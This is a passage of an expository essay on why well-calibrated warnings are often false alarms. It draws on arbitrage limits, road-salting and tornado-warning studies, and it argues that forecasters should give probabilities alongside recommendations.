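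Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, explain why even professional investors can't always wait for prices to correct. In their example, a trader sees two identical contracts at different prices in London and Frankfurt, buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, expecting the prices to converge. If the gap widens first, the exchange demands more money. A trader who can't pay has to close the trade at a loss, even if the prices are certain to converge eventually.

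Most such traders also manage other people's money. Their clients can't easily tell whether a loss is due to bad luck or bad judgement, so they may reasonably withdraw money after one. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the amount a fund has left is

new funds = old funds × (a × x + 1 − a)

where x is the value of the investment as a share of what it was before and a measures how strongly clients react. Suppose a fund of 100 loses 10%, so that x is 0.9. If a is 1, nobody withdraws money and the fund has 90 left. If a is 3, clients withdraw another 20 and it has 70. The fund is then short of money just when the price is most wrong and the expected profit is greatest.

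Their model concerns an asset that is too cheap and may get cheaper. A short seller in a bubble faces the reverse problem, because the share is too expensive and may get more expensive. She could limit her loss by buying a put option instead, which gives her the right to sell the share at a fixed price. But if the price doesn't fall until a month after the option expires, she loses what she paid for it.

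The short seller needs to know roughly when the price will fall, or have enough money to survive being early. The dam's owner doesn't have this problem, because a permanent repair costs no more if a year passes without a disaster. Investors who are sure of a crash but not of its date can still act by refusing to buy the shares, or by owning fewer. They may miss a large gain, but that can't bankrupt them.

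### Why a correct warning is often a false alarm

When a precaution costs much less than the loss it would prevent, the cost-loss rule calls for a warning even if the event is unlikely. Most warnings may then be false alarms. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the share of false alarms is one minus the average probability of the event when forecasters issue warnings. The villagers in the fable stopped responding to the shepherd boy after two or three false alarms. If he had raised the alarm only on nights when the chance of a wolf was just over 10%, nearly nine in ten of his alarms would have been false.

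LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested how people respond to such warnings. They asked students at the University of Washington to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the students should have salted whenever the chance of frost was above 20%. A computer program advised some students to salt at that threshold and others at a higher or lower one. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, his doctoral dissertation, gives the figures from which the following results over 60 nights can be worked out:

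| Chance of frost at which the program advised salting | Warnings | False alarms | Frosts without a warning | Cost of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

Although 64% of the warnings at the correct threshold were false alarms, using that threshold cost the least. Raising it to 40% removed 21 false alarms but left nine more frosts without a warning and cost $15,000 more.

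People who worry more about a very bad result than about a poor average should accept even more false alarms. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the example of a hazard that strikes on one day in 30 and costs ten times as much as the precaution. Users who want the lowest average loss should accept false alarms on about 8% of the days when the hazard doesn't strike, while those who want to limit their total loss in an unusually bad month should accept them on about 23%. By his formulas, about five in six warnings would be false in the first case and nine in ten in the second.

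False alarms are easy to criticise because everyone notices the cancelled plans and empty shelves, as The Spinoff points out, while nobody notices a lack of preparation if the disaster doesn't come. Mackie (2016) warns in *‘Deaf Ears’* that officials may delay or soften warnings for fear that the public will tire of them. Whether they are right to do so depends on how much false alarms reduce people's willingness to respond.

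### Do people stop listening?

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this question in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In laboratory experiments, he told volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. They showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time. People who are less afraid may still be just as willing to take precautions, and other researchers have looked for a drop in that willingness outside the laboratory.

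About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes that struck different parts of the United States from 1986 to 2004. They estimated that, other things being equal, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher. They also estimated that a fall in the national share of false alarms over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

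These effects are large and concern actual deaths, not what people say they would do. But Simmons and Sutter didn't observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in ways the researchers couldn't fully account for.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of tornado warnings about what they had done in response. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or other protective action. Yet the actual share of false alarms in a county didn't predict how common its residents thought they were. If false alarms do make people respond less, it apparently isn't because people keep an accurate count of them. Many people also define a false alarm differently from the National Weather Service, and some count a warning as false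 if the tornado misses their own home.

A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, found no such effect in four 2016 surveys of a total of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. On average, people thought 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, when the actual rate for their counties was nearly 90%. A county's actual rate predicted neither people's estimates nor whether they reported taking action after a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action, which is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

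When Lim and colleagues asked how people would react to a false alarm, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, but 44% said they would be more critical of them. People may not know how they would behave, and those who remember taking shelter may misremember other things. The surveys were poorly suited to detecting an effect of the actual false-alarm rate, because about 30% of the participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been a false alarm.

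Earlier research is also mixed. Trainor and colleagues report that most studies of hurricanes and floods found no effect from false alarms. Lim and colleagues cite one study in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced people's trust in the National Weather Service. Officials who issue fewer warnings to protect their credibility may therefore lose it when they miss a tornado.

In the road-salting experiment, LeClerc and Joslyn varied the number of false alarms while keeping the weather the same. They analysed the decisions of 354 students after excluding some participants. Average trust in the advice, on a scale from 1 to 6, was 2.3 among students who had the most false alarms and 2.8 among those who had the fewest. But the students followed the advice more closely at the 20% and 30% thresholds than at 10% and 40%. The advice they trusted most was also the most expensive to follow.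 LeClerc suggests that missed frosts may have hurt the students' decisions at the 40% threshold.

According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect of false alarms moderate. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to the students' trust, compliance or the quality of their decisions.

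These studies suggest that false alarms can reduce people's response, but that the effect is often small and sometimes absent. They give some support to Marcus's fear that early AI forecasts will make people ignore later warnings, although none covered warnings about a single event decades away.

### Should forecasters warn less often?

Roulston and Smith calculated what a forecaster should do if false alarms do make people stop responding. In their simplest case, every probability from 0% to 100% is equally common, and the share of people who respond to a warning equals the threshold for issuing it. If the boy raises the alarm at 10%, for example, only one villager in ten comes. The table applies their formula to the village, treating the response rate as the chance that the villagers come:

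| Threshold for raising the alarm | Chance that the villagers respond | Average cost per night |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | $57 |
| 10% | 10% | $276 |
| 59% | 59% | $199 |

The best threshold for these impatient villagers is 59%, almost six times what the cost-loss rule gives. Roulston and Smith note that this is close to the 60% that the UK Met Office was then using for its early warnings of severe weather. But raising the threshold recovers only about a third of what the village loses through its impatience. The village would do much better if its people understood why most alarms have to be false.

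The advantage is smaller still for rare events. When high probabilities are uncommon and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cuts the average cost by less than 5%. People then respond only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur. The calculation also depends on how quickly people lose patience, which Roulston and Smith say is poorly understood.

### Giving the probability

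A forecaster who states the probability doesn't have to choose one threshold for everybody. Someone camping below the dam can leave easily and might do so at a 0.1% risk. A hospital in the same valley, where moving patients is expensive and could harm them, might wait until the risk was much higher. If the risk is between their thresholds and the forecaster says only "leave" or "stay", the advice will be wrong for one of them.

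LeClerc and Joslyn also gave some of the students the chance of frost as well as the advice. Among students whose program used the correct 20% threshold, this cut the average expected cost of a decision from $1,050 to $991, where the best possible was $920. The students who saw the probability also followed the advice more closely. Giving the probability therefore helped more than reducing the number of false alarms.

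Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a similar advantage in a game with 30 students in each group. In each of 100 rounds, a student could pay a fixed cost for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of the loss varied by round and averaged 50%. When protection cost 75 tokens, taking the risk was usually better, so a forecast was most useful when it showed that a student should pay. In the rounds when students should have paid, those who saw the probability did so 88% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw only a recommendation.

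Recommendations worked slightly better when the right choice was to take the risk as usual, with 86% of students' choices correct compared with 81%. Giving both the recommendation and the probability captured most of the benefit of each. Students became less willing to depart from their usual choice as they saw more forecasts turn out wrong, especially when they had only a recommendation. In a second experiment, explaining how the recommendations had been calculated made little difference, and students still needed to see the probability itself.

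Neither experiment compared a probability with a date. But "the dam will break in year 12" leaves out the uncertainty, as a bare recommendation does, so it should lose credibility faster than a probability if year 12 passes and the dam holds. The students also saw the results of 60 or 100 forecasts, so they could learn what a 20% chance meant in practice. Someone living below a dam may have only that dam to judge by and, as The Spinoff notes, may take "70%" to mean near-certainty.

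A useful warning about the dam would give both the 3.5% chance that it breaks in the next year and the 70% chance that it breaks within 20 years. Residents need the first figure to decide whether to leave, and the owner needs the second to decide whether to pay for the repair. The engineer should update both every year.
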